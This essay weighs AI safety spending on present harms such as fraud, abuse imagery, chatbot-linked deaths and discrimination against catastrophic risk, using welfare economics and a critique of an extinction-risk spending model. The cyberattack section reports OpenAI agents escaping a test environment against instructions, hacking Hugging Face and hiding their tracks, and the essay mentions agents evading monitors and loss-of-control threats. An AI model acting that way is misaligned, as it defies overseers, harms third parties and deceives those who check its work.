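# Dividing AI safety effort between present harms and catastrophic risk

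## What is being divided, and what "substitutes" and "complements" mean

Governments, charities and AI companies spend money and staff time on making artificial intelligence safe. Some of that effort goes to reducing the harm AI systems already do to people, and some goes to lowering the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Researchers in AI ethics mostly do the first kind of work and researchers in AI safety mostly do the second. The two communities have argued for years over which kind should get more money and staff time.

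Suppose a ministry has $100 million to spend and two lists of projects. The first list has a hotline for victims of voice-cloning fraud, software that finds AI-generated abuse imagery, and audits of hiring tools for discrimination. The second has tests of whether AI agents evade the people monitoring them, research on keeping very capable systems under control, and a plan for shutting down a system that has spread across many data centres. The ministry cannot pay for everything. It could fund only one list, split the money equally between the two, or choose project by project. To choose well project by project, it has to know whether funding a project on one list changes the value of a project on the other.

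Present harms are the damage that AI systems in use today do to people, such as fraud, abuse imagery, discrimination or injury to users. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes a loss large enough to change the consumption or population of whole societies. Extinction-level risk is the part of catastrophic risk that covers losses no one survives, which can happen only once. An engineered disease that killed a tenth of humanity would be a catastrophe but not an extinction. The survivors could rebuild, and they could also suffer another catastrophe.

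These categories differ in the size of the harm, not its timing. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, proposed dropping the usual labels "near-term" and "long-term" because estimates of the time until AI could rival humanity for control had fallen from decades to, in many cases, less than ten years. The case for dropping them is stronger now. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that in September 2026 the safety researcher Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

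Some cyberattacks fall between the definitions. A thief who uses a chatbot to write a convincing email and empties one bank account has done present harm. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, recounts a harder case. In 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that act on their own over many steps) broke out of a test environment, reached the open internet against explicit instructions and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. By size, an attack on one company is a present harm, but the agents worked together, disobeyed orders and tried to cover their tracks, which is the behaviour that people who fear a catastrophe worry about. On a larger scale, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months, according to Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Hospitals and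 payment systems depend on the internet, so a lasting loss of it would count as a catastrophe. Better defences for ordinary servers therefore belong on both of the ministry's lists.

Money, researchers, computing time at AI laboratories and the hours that legislators have for AI are all scarce, and they need not be divided in the same proportions.

Money moves easily in principle, but donors have their own purposes. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, report that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to safety research focused on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Such a donor might well keep the money rather than spend it on audits of hiring systems. Researchers move slowly, since changing field means learning new methods and finding new colleagues. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind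 the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 conference papers and found that over 80% of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics. Computing time is the most rigid of the four resources, because a processor running one experiment cannot run another at the same time, though the competing use may well be the laboratory's next product rather than the other kind of safety work. Legislative time is limited by a committee's sitting days, but one bill can carry clauses on both discrimination and loss of control. A government could sensibly give most of its research money to catastrophic risk and most of its parliamentary hours to present harms, or the reverse.

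### Three positions

**Catastrophe first.** In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement does not rank extinction risk above present harms, and the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, asked governments to confront it while they grapple with misuse and misinformation. Hinton did rank them in a remark that Häggström quotes, calling replacement by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, while insisting that those "need to be confronted urgently".

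The best argument for this position is that nobody can compensate anyone for an extinction or learn from it, so all the work has to come before, whereas a company can withdraw a biased hiring tool and compensate the applicants it turned away. Even counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, cutting the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point (an illustrative figure) would save eight million of them in expectation. Häggström, who has often appealed to future generations, now finds it more persuasive in public debate to stress that everyone alive is at risk. The argument depends on whether the danger is big enough, and tractable enough, for such a cut to be possible. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment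 of humanity. These are opinions about something without precedent, but most come from academics with no company to promote.

Bengio restated the case in September 2026 in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, which named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control of AI. He asked for licensing of the most advanced systems and proof of safety before training. His priority is wider than preventing extinction, since concentration of power could leave everyone alive.

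**Present harms first.** The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, answered the 2023 statement by reissuing an earlier reply. DAIR wrote that the harms are "real and present" and result from the acts of people and corporations, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Roytburg and Miller call the underlying complaint the Distraction Argument, which holds that focusing on unlikely but enormous catastrophes diverts limited talent, funding and attention from harms that people already suffer, disproportionately in marginalised communities.

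Loi and colleagues, writing for the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, made the most careful version of this complaint. They object to a calculation that multiplies any probability of extinction, even 1%, by the value of practically endless future generations. The product is larger than the value of any present harm, so present harms rank lower before anyone has looked at the evidence about them. The probability comes from expert judgement rather than observed frequency, and the calculation leaves out human rights. They write that work on the two kinds of danger could in theory inform each other, but that this "complementarity breaks down" when one framework is built to override the other.

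That objection is fair against sums that run over all future people. It is much weaker against a sum over the eight billion people now alive, where a cheap and reliable remedy for a present harm can still rank higher. The same paper also argues that rights violations can erode democracy, that an eroded democracy coordinates badly, and that a world that cannot coordinate cannot deal with an existential threat. This argument should concern even a funder who cares only about catastrophe. Loi and colleagues concede that empirical research is needed to show how far priority-setting neglects such causal chains.

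Critics in 2026 have focused more on who benefits from warnings of extinction. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that many AI risks are real but argues that a decade of these warnings has made the leading companies richer and more powerful. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies to cigarette makers, who sowed doubt about the evidence against them, and argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with future risks. Duran (2026) interviewed Gebru in November 2026 for *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, and Gebru concentrated on the environmental harm from data centres. Alexander replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. A warning can be accurate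 even if it helps the companies, so a ministry can't decide how to spend by judging their motives.

Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, saw the two efforts competing only for media attention, nearly all of which she would happily have given to current problems. She saw "two growing pies" of funding rather than one fixed pie, because donors to advanced AI safety cared about that problem in particular and would not otherwise have paid for work on, say, bias. The two fields also attracted different kinds of people, and few researchers had left one for the other. She thought both efforts gain from research on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and on adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail).

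The strength of this argument is its focus on where a particular dollar or person would otherwise have gone. Its weakness is that it is now dated. Krakovna described a field that was still very small, whereas Marcus estimates that people worried about extinction have since attracted perhaps close to a billion dollars in funding. Later writers keep the conclusion but base it more on shared problems. Roytburg and Miller call the two outlooks "profoundly complementary", arguing that a safe system must be just and a just one must be robust and controllable.

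Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, are more guarded. They describe a struggle over scarce resources, including attention and funding, and recommend joint work on particular problems without promising to reconcile the two communities. They collected 3,555 papers from both fields and had a language model score how far each paper engages with the other side and how far it combines the two sides' concerns. They classified 95.4% of the papers as disengaged and only 32 papers as confrontational. Open hostility is therefore rare in the research literature, but disengagement is poor evidence of harmony, because two groups that never cite each other can still apply to the same ministry for funding.

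### Four questions inside the word "trade-off"

People who disagree about whether there is a trade-off are often answering different questions.

One question is whether both efforts draw on a single fixed budget. The ministry's efforts do, so a million dollars for the hotline is a million less for testing agents. Efforts funded by all the world's donors may not. Either way, we can't tell from competition for a budget whether the efforts help or hinder each other. Bread and butter, for example, compete for the same grocery money, but most people value each more when they have the other.

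In economics, two efforts are substitutes if doing more of one lowers the value of doing more of the other, and complements if it raises that value. If V(a, b) is the total benefit of effort a on present harms and effort b on catastrophic risk, the efforts are complements where ∂²V/∂a∂b is positive and substitutes where it is negative. Where it is zero, doing more of one doesn't change the value of doing more of the other.

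Suppose an anti-fraud programme will bring benefits worth 100 many years from now, unless a catastrophe wipes them out first. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, the programme is worth 80. If other work cuts that chance to 10%, the programme is worth 90, so the two efforts are complements. When economists value reducing one danger, they call the other dangers that remain the background risk. Here, lowering the background risk raises the value of fighting fraud.

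Suppose that 100 dangerous customers try to open accounts with an AI company. Monitoring, bought to prevent catastrophic misuse, would stop 50 of them on its own. But the company already has identity checks against fraud, and those turn away 60. If monitoring catches half of the remaining 40, it stops 20 customers instead of 50. The checks and the monitoring are substitutes, although both are good ideas. When the dangers are large, the spending itself also matters, because paying to remove one leaves society with less for the rest. Comparing costs and benefits case by case can then mislead.

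A third meaning of the word concerns shared measures, which are single actions that reduce both present harms and catastrophic risk. Server defences and interpretability are candidates. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the two fields overlap most in their concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, which suggests where to look for more. A shared measure belongs on both of the ministry's lists, but it does not make everything else on those lists complementary. Once better defences keep most attackers out, the fraud hotline and the emergency shutdown plan may each be needed less, and they still compete for the remaining money.

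Attention to one danger might also enlarge or shrink the total budget for making AI safe. Häggström describes two neighbouring fields, AI safety and AI ethics, that share a pool of resources. Say the pool is 100, with 60 for safety and 40 for ethics (again illustrative), and publicity raises the amount for safety to 75. If the pool is fixed, ethics falls to 25, but if the publicity also enlarges the pool to 130, ethics rises to 55. Häggström treats whether the pool grows or shrinks as an empirical question, and the early tests he cites suggest growth but don't settle it. Marcus thinks the warnings also bring billions in investment to the companies building the systems, which this model leaves out. If so, the danger could grow along with the safety budget.

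Separating the questions removes some of the disagreement. Krakovna could be right that the two efforts seldom share donors, and AlgorithmWatch could be right that they share legislators' attention. Neither finding would show whether success against one danger makes the other more or less worth fighting.

### Putting both lists in the same units

To compare a hotline with a shutdown plan, the ministry needs a common measure, and welfare economics, the study of how well off people are, has several. One is willingness to pay (WTP), the largest share of consumption (everything people use, from food to medical care) that society would give up to remove a danger. For illustration, if a country consumes $1 trillion a year and would give up at most $30 billion of it to be rid of AI fraud, its WTP is 3%. WTP measures only the benefit of removing the danger, which must still be compared with the cost.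 Considered on its own, AI fraud would be worth removing at a cost of 1% of consumption but not at 5%.

An extra dollar adds less to a person's well-being the richer they are. Economists call this gain the dollar's marginal utility, and relative risk aversion, written η, measures how fast it falls as consumption rises. At consumption c, marginal utility is proportional to c^(−η). When η = 1, utility is logarithmic, and doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. At higher values of η, that value falls faster. The same rule makes large losses disproportionately bad, because each further dollar lost hurts more when a catastrophe has left the survivors poor.

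To compare deaths with money, we can use the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their chance of dying. US policy puts it at about $10 million per life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This rate is not the price of any particular person's life, and it holds only for small risks, since hardly anyone could pay $10 million to escape certain death.

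The hazard, written λ, is the yearly rate at which a catastrophe arrives. If it stays constant, the chance of at least one catastrophe within T years is 1 − e^(−λT). In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, in a post that Marcus quotes and disputes. Setting 1 − e^(−10λ) equal to 0.10 gives λ ≈ 0.0105, so Hubinger's estimate implies an average hazard of at least about 1% a year. At that rate, the chance over a four-year budget is about 4%. A ministry that agreed with Marcus could use the same formula with a much smaller λ.

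## Estimating the cost of present harms

To express a present harm as a yearly share of consumption, the ministry starts from a count of complaints, images or deaths. Most victims never report, so the count has to go up. Some of the harm would have happened without AI, so it has to come down again. Deaths need a money value. In symbols:

share of consumption = (R × m × a + D × VSL) / C

Here R is the reported financial loss, m is the ratio of total losses to reported losses, a is the fraction of losses that AI added, D is the number of deaths AI added, VSL is the value of a statistical life and C is yearly consumption. The fraction a is the counterfactual correction, which removes losses that would have happened without AI. Official statistics almost never include it.

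### Fraud, from complaints to consumption

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects complaints about online crime from the American public. It first tracked AI in its 2025 figures. According to the trade publication PPC Land, 22,364 of about a million complaints mentioned AI, and they accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in total losses. Investment fraud made up $632 million of the AI losses. Scams in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in an emergency came to just over $5 million.

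IC3 analysts applied the AI label only when the victim mentioned AI. The label misses cases because someone who chats for weeks with a generated persona may never suspect that AI is involved. IC3 notes beside its tables that the label describes the tool a criminal used and serves only for tracking, so it also overlaps with the ordinary crime types. Adding AI losses to investment losses would count the same money twice.

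For m, the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) uses 7.1, because a 2017 government survey found that only about 14% of financial fraud victims report to law enforcement. That raises the $893 million to $6.3 billion. Other studies estimate that 4–5% of victims report, which implies a multiplier of 20 to 25. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to Congress by the US consumer protection agency, cites one such study and estimates that all fraud in 2024 may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion, compared with some $12 billion reported. But these multipliers assume that victims who don't report lost as much, on average, as those who do. Someone who lost $60 is surely less likely to report it to the FBI than someone who lost a pension, so the larger multipliers probably overstate the total, and even 7.1 may. The federation is suing Meta over scam advertisements,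 so it has a reason to want a large number, though it chose the lower multiplier.

Evidence about criminals' use of AI comes mostly from what they write to each other. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) searched fraud and hacking communities on Dread, a dark-web forum, for 32 AI-related expressions and found them in 0.30% of posts and comments. The monthly average rose from 1.4 mentions before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 after it, but 62% of all mentions were in a single hacking community. The sections where people carry out fraud and cash out the proceeds had eight mentions in total. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) drew on more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages and found little disruption so far. AI had mattered most in activities that criminals had already automated, such as social media bots, gaming search engines and some romance scams.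 *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) tested models on romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives, and found that text models gave limited help unless the tester used advanced tricks to get round their safeguards.

All this suggests that a is low, but not zero. The FBI blames much cryptocurrency investment fraud on organised groups in Southeast Asia, and a group that runs its own compound doesn't need to ask for advice on a forum. Hughes and colleagues left organised crime out of their study, and the Dread data stop in late 2025.

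The three versions of the calculation below use a figure of about $21 trillion a year for US consumption. The values of a and the numbers of deaths are illustrative.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported losses | $893 million | $893 million | $4.3 billion |
| Including unreported losses (× 7.1) | $6.3 billion | $6.3 billion | $30.3 billion |
| Fraction AI added | 10% | 50% | 100% |
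| Money loss due to AI | $0.6 billion | $3.2 billion | $30.3 billion |
| Added deaths, at $10 million each | none | 20 ($0.2 billion) | 100 ($1 billion) |
| Share of consumption | 0.003% | 0.016% | 0.15% |

The high column attributes the whole rise in reported losses between 2024 and 2025 to AI, whether or not the losses were labeled as AI-related. That is almost certainly too much, since the FTC's figures show reported fraud losses rising every year since 2020, well before ChatGPT. But it isn't a strict upper limit, because AI may have contributed to the earlier rises. Deaths belong in the table because some victims become suicidal, though nobody has counted the deaths. One FBI operation that warns people who are being defrauded referred 38 of them for suicide intervention.

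These shares are expected losses, and willingness to pay should be somewhat higher. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone faces a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of losing half of that year's consumption. The expected loss is 0.05% of consumption. At η = 1, the share w that a person would give up to remove the risk solves ln(1 − w) = 0.001 × ln(0.5), which gives about 0.07%. At η = 2 it is about 0.1%, or twice the expected loss. Fraud losses fall heavily on a few people, with complainants aged 60 and over losing $38,500 on average. Doubling the middle estimate to account for this gives about 0.03% of consumption.

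### Sexual abuse imagery

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, its built-in chatbot, to undress women and children in photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted over 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. They used AI models to sort 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate used a wider definition of sexualised images and estimated more than three million, including 23,000 of children. The estimate for children extrapolates from 101 images in a random sample of 20,000, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 18,000 to 28,000.

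Unusually, we can estimate the counterfactual here from the data. If 41% of the earlier images were sexualised, as in the later period, there were about 128,000 sexualised images before the surge, which added roughly 1.7 million. Some of those users might otherwise have used other tools, but that could hardly account for most of the surge, because Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, held only 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

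Counts of child abuse material need more care. NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child exploitation, received 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024, according to its page *Generative AI (GAI)*. Amazon sent 1.1 million of these, and they contained no information that investigators could act on. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, explains that Amazon had been scanning its training data and reporting matches with known images of real victims. Techdirt, a technology news site, calculates that nearly 80% of the "generative AI" reports in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated abuse imagery. Only about 7,000 reports in the whole year concerned users who had made or possessed such imagery. Another 145,000 concerned users who had put existing abuse files into AI tools, and in 133,000 the use of AI was unclear.

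Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, confirm each item. They found 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). That is more than 260 times as many, but still about 5% of the 63,682 videos in the IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025*. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) counts realistic AI-generated images and videos together and reports a much smaller rise of 14%, to 8,029 items.

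None of these counts measures the number of children harmed. NCMEC knows of more than 275 direct victims identified in 2024 and 2025. UNICEF's *'Deepfake abuse is abuse'* (2026) estimates that in 11 countries at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year, based on surveys of about 1,000 children aged 12 to 17 in each country. The surveys include children who told no authority, but the results depend on what the children knew and how they understood the question. If society would pay $10,000 to spare one child this (an illustrative value), the annual cost is $12 billion by UNICEF's figure and about $1.4 million by NCMEC's. The two figures cover different countries, but a gap this wide comes mainly from the method of counting, and a more accurate value than $10,000 would not close it.

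### Deaths and mental-health injury linked to chatbots

The public record here consists largely of lawsuits. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a summary of court dockets on an app maker's website, reports that by 25 October 2026 no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. Character.AI had settled cases, but settlements don't establish what caused the harm. In the same month, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers another suit, in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. These cases can't set a minimum or maximum for D, because allegations may be wrong and most bereaved families never sue.

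Counting every suicide that followed conversations with a chatbot would not show how many the chatbot caused. Suppose 10 million people use one for emotional support, and 14 in 100,000 would die by suicide in a year anyway (all numbers here are illustrative). Then 1,400 users would die by suicide that year even if the chatbot made no difference. If it raised the rate by 2%, it would add 28 deaths, a loss valued at $280 million, or 0.0013% of US consumption. If it lowered the rate by 2%, it would prevent the same number. A handful of court cases can't distinguish these two situations, but comparing similar groups of users before and after a change in the chatbot's design might.

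Injuries could easily cost more in total than deaths. If 10,000 people each suffered a serious mental-health injury valued at 1% of a statistical life, the injuries would cost $1 billion, several times as much as the 28 deaths.

### Discriminatory decisions

There is hardly any count of cases from which to estimate the cost of discrimination by AI systems, because rejected applicants seldom learn that a tool scored them, let alone that it scored others differently. Audits can measure the disparity in a particular tool's scores, but nobody can extrapolate from that to the whole economy without knowing which tools employers, landlords and banks use.

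Suppose a hiring tool screens 200,000 minority applicants a year and wrongly rejects 2 more in every 100 of them than of equally qualified majority applicants. That is 4,000 additional wrongful rejections. If half of those people find an equally good job at once and the rest lose $5,000 each, the cost is $10 million, or about 0.00005% of US consumption. But if the recruiters whom the tool replaced had a gap of 3 in 100, the tool prevents 2,000 wrongful rejections a year. Correcting for this counterfactual turns the tool's harm into a benefit, even though the 4,000 additional wrongful rejections still occur.

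### AI-assisted cyberattacks

PPC Land's account of the FBI figures lists $18.8 million in AI-related losses from personal data breaches, out of $1.3 billion that IC3 recorded for all such breaches. Ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment, brought more than 3,600 complaints but only about $32 million in reported losses. That total is implausibly low for attacks that fell most heavily on manufacturers, healthcare and government facilities. It is low because complaints seldom include costs such as a hospital's lost working days.

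Hughes and colleagues found that AI mostly helped people who already had the skills, and mostly with the ordinary programming that cybercrime involves. Beginners did better with ready-made scripts. I trust these findings more as a description of the years they cover than as a guide to 2027. The same paper reports that available models had not yet shown the ability to break out of a test environment, but the agents that hacked Hugging Face did break out of one. Losses from cyberattacks also vary widely from year to year, so an average over several quiet years is a poor guide to the cost of a year in which one attack stops a payment system.

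### How much of the harm known measures could remove

A ministry that ranked these classes by size could spend its money badly, because the best allocation depends on how much harm the next dollar would remove. Suppose, for illustration, that one harm costs $10 billion a year and the best available programme removes 1% of it for $50 million. Another harm costs $500 million a year, and a programme removes 60% of it for $10 million. The first programme returns $2 for every dollar and the second returns $30, although the second harm is one-twentieth the size.

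The Grok episode resembles the second harm. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, found that around half of the images Grok posted on X in late December showed people in minimal attire. By mid-January, after X had restricted the feature, the share was below 10%. The restriction probably cost X little, since rival companies already had such filters. *Grok'd*, an analysis by the British investigative group CIR, notes that ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana, which have these filters, have been "far less visibly abused at scale". But AI Forensics found that people could still make sexualised images on Grok's own website, often far more explicit ones, so the fall on X overstates how much abuse the restriction prevented.

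Known measures against fraud save a lot of money, but only a small share of what is lost. In 2025 an FBI team working with banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that thieves tried to move in the cases it took up. A separate operation warned 3,780 people that they were being defrauded, 78% of whom did not know it, and saved them $226 million by the FBI's own estimate. Together these sums equal about 4% of all losses reported to IC3. If the warnings cost $20 million a year (an illustrative figure), they saved about $11 for each dollar spent. Stopping scams before they reach people may do better. According to PPC Land, reports of deepfake scam advertisements on Google fell by 90% after the company changed its policies, though that number comes from Google and some of the advertisers may have moved elsewhere.

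Freezing a transfer works whether or not the thief used AI, so the ministry should credit it with all the fraud it stops, without a counterfactual correction. The correction matters for measures that act on the AI system, such as a filter that blocks it from writing scam messages. If fraudsters would have written the messages themselves, the filter prevents very little fraud.

We have much less evidence on how to prevent chatbot injuries and discrimination. A company can make its chatbot end certain conversations or refer the user to a crisis line, and an employer can audit a hiring tool and change it. Without trials that measure how many injuries or wrongful rejections these steps prevent, the ministry would be guessing at the return. Paying for such a trial may be the best first use of the money.

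### Totals that mislead

Incident databases cover every kind of harm in one list and are useful for learning what kinds exist. Their counts are a poor measure of total harm, because they count events that journalists wrote about, and those events differ widely in scale. In a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the entry *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) covers about 3 million images, while another entry might cover one chatbot's rude reply. A rise in the number of incidents could mean more harm or more reporters, and harms that make poor stories, like a slightly biased credit score, hardly appear.

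The fault in security companies' forecasts is a conflict of interest. A firm that sells deepfake detection gains from a frightening estimate of deepfake losses, and its customers rarely check the estimate afterwards. The figure may still be correct, but the ministry should ask for the raw count, multiplier and assumed growth rate behind it, and should leave it out if the firm won't provide them.

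Job losses are so large that counting them wrongly could swamp everything else in the calculation. Suppose AI does for $5,000 the work of a translator who earned $50,000, and she is out of work for a year (illustrative figures again). She loses $50,000, but most of that is a transfer to her former clients, who save $45,000. The loss to society as a whole is $5,000, plus whatever unemployment does to her health and happiness. If she found work at $35,000, total income would rise even though she was worse off. Fraud is also a transfer, but economists normally give a thief's gains no weight, and for a US calculation much of the money leaves the country anyway. Anyone estimating the worldwide cost would have to justify ignoring the thief's gains, and would also have to count the harm to the trafficking victims whom the scam compounds use as forced labour.

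### Unequal incomes and violated rights

The translator's clients may be richer than she is, in which case she loses more from each dollar moved to them than they gain, and a simple sum misses this. Willingness to pay (WTP) has the same defect. If two people would each give up 1% of their consumption to be safe from the same abuse, and one consumes $100,000 a year and the other $10,000, their WTP is $1,000 and $100. A ministry that maximised total WTP would place ten times as much value on protecting the first person. The method would therefore undervalue harm to poor and marginalised people, the harm that worries many critics most.

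Distributional weights address this part of the objection. The analyst multiplies each person's dollars by (c̄/c)^η, where c is that person's consumption and c̄ is a reference level. With c̄ at $100,000 and η = 1, the poorer person's $100 gets a weight of 10 and counts as $1,000, the same as the richer person's. At η = 2, the weight is 100 and the $100 counts as $10,000. US agencies do something similar for deaths when they apply one value of a statistical life to rich and poor alike. The weights must also apply to costs, since a measure funded by a tax on the poor has a weighted cost higher than its dollar cost.

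The analyst still has to choose η. Evidence on how people treat risks to their own income helps, but how much a government should favour the poor is partly a moral question, and raising η from 1 to 2 changed the answer tenfold. The weights also don't answer the other half of the objection. A wealthy applicant whom a tool rejects because of her race has been wronged, yet her complaint gets a lower weight because of her income. The 4,000 people in the hiring example lost $10 million in total, or $2,500 each, but few of them would accept that figure as a full account of what happened.

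The usual reply is to treat rights as constraints. The ministry first rules out certain outcomes, such as a public agency deciding benefit claims with a tool it knows to be discriminatory, and then spends the remaining money where it does the most good. This works well when the state would be the violator, because it can stop using the tool. It is harder to apply when the violators are private companies or criminals. No budget reduces their violations to zero, so the ministry has to choose a tolerable level, and that choice again puts a price on violations. If the last $10 million spent on enforcement prevents 20 violations, the ministry has in effect valued preventing each one at $500,000 or more.

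Constraints can also conflict, and they give little guidance about risk. A catastrophe would violate the right to life of everyone it killed. Anyone who holds that an action breaches a constraint if it is sure to violate one person's privacy must also decide whether a 1% chance of killing millions breaches one, and how low the chance would have to be for it not to.

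## Estimating what it is worth to reduce extinction risk

To value a reduction in extinction risk, an analyst has to estimate how likely extinction is, how much people value the rest of their lives, and how much a given amount of spending would lower the risk. The analyst has to rely on estimates because extinction would leave no records to count, whereas present harms leave complaints, images and court files.

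Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, combined these estimates in a small model. A typical person has income y, spends x on lowering the risk and consumes the rest, c = y − x. At the end of a period of T years, everyone dies with probability q(x). Those who survive enjoy the rest of their lives, worth V. The person chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − q(x)) β V

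where β discounts the future. At the best x, the last dollar is worth the same in either use:

u′(c) = −q′(x) β V

The left side is the enjoyment lost by consuming a dollar less. The right side is the fall in the probability of extinction that the dollar buys, times the value of the life it protects. If s is the share of income spent on the risk, the condition becomes

s/(1 − s) = (elasticity of risk to spending) × (risk) × (value of remaining life in years of consumption)

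The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones used a cautious elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption at the US average of $56,000 a year. Multiplying these gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so society should spend just under 1.8% of GDP.

For exact results he needed a curve linking spending to risk:

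q(x) = (1 − φ)q₀ + φq₀e^(−αx)

Here q₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of it that money could remove, and α sets how fast spending removes that fraction. Jones set α using ξ, the share of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on it. His baseline has a 1% risk ten years away, φ and ξ equal to one half, η = 2, a discount rate of about 1% a year and no weight on future people. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The other rows change one assumption at a time.

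| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2 |
| Modest concern for future people | 29.5 |

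Making spending more effective doesn't always raise the best amount to spend. When spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, society removes most of that risk sooner and spends less than at baseline.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including a risk anywhere from 0 to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the simulations and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. A smaller programme, costing less than 1% of GDP, was best in fewer than 2%.

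Spending should be zero when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones writes this condition, approximately, as

ξ × T × WTP < 1

Willingness to pay (WTP) here is the value, in years of GDP, of the lives threatened by the removable risk. After ten years of ageing and discounting, a remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption, and 0.5% of 120 is 0.6. The baseline score is therefore 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above one. If spending could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the score would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero.

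### Ten years of costs

The baseline fails a simple check because the programme costs about four times as much as it gains. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth 0.4 years of GDP (a third of 1% of 120 years).

The units seem to be mismatched. The model counts ten years of spending when it calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year's spending when it compares the cost with the value of life, which is measured in units of one year's consumption. Jones's introduction does spread the payment over time, and gives a figure of 5–10% of income a year before adjusting for spending that works imperfectly.

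If costs and benefits both cover the whole decade, T drops out of the condition. Its baseline value is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the optimal spending on a 1% risk is zero. For a ten-year period, the correction means that each result applies to a risk ten times as large, so the 15.8% applies to a risk of 10% and the 8.3% to a risk of 5%. The rough figure of 1.8% becomes 1.8% of a single year's GDP, or about 0.18% a year for ten years, which for the United States is still more than $50 billion a year. Optimal spending would be zero in many more than a third of the simulations.

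So Jones's percentages are too high for the risks he attaches to them. His broader claim that society should spend far more than it does could still be right, but that depends on how much the spending reduces risk.

### What a dollar buys

The effect of spending on extinction risk is the weakest input. The value of a statistical life comes from thousands of observed choices about wages and safety, and the probability of extinction at least comes from surveys, but there is no comparable source for the effect of spending. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, lists the effectiveness of mitigation among the unknowns that rule out an exact figure. Jones still thought the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

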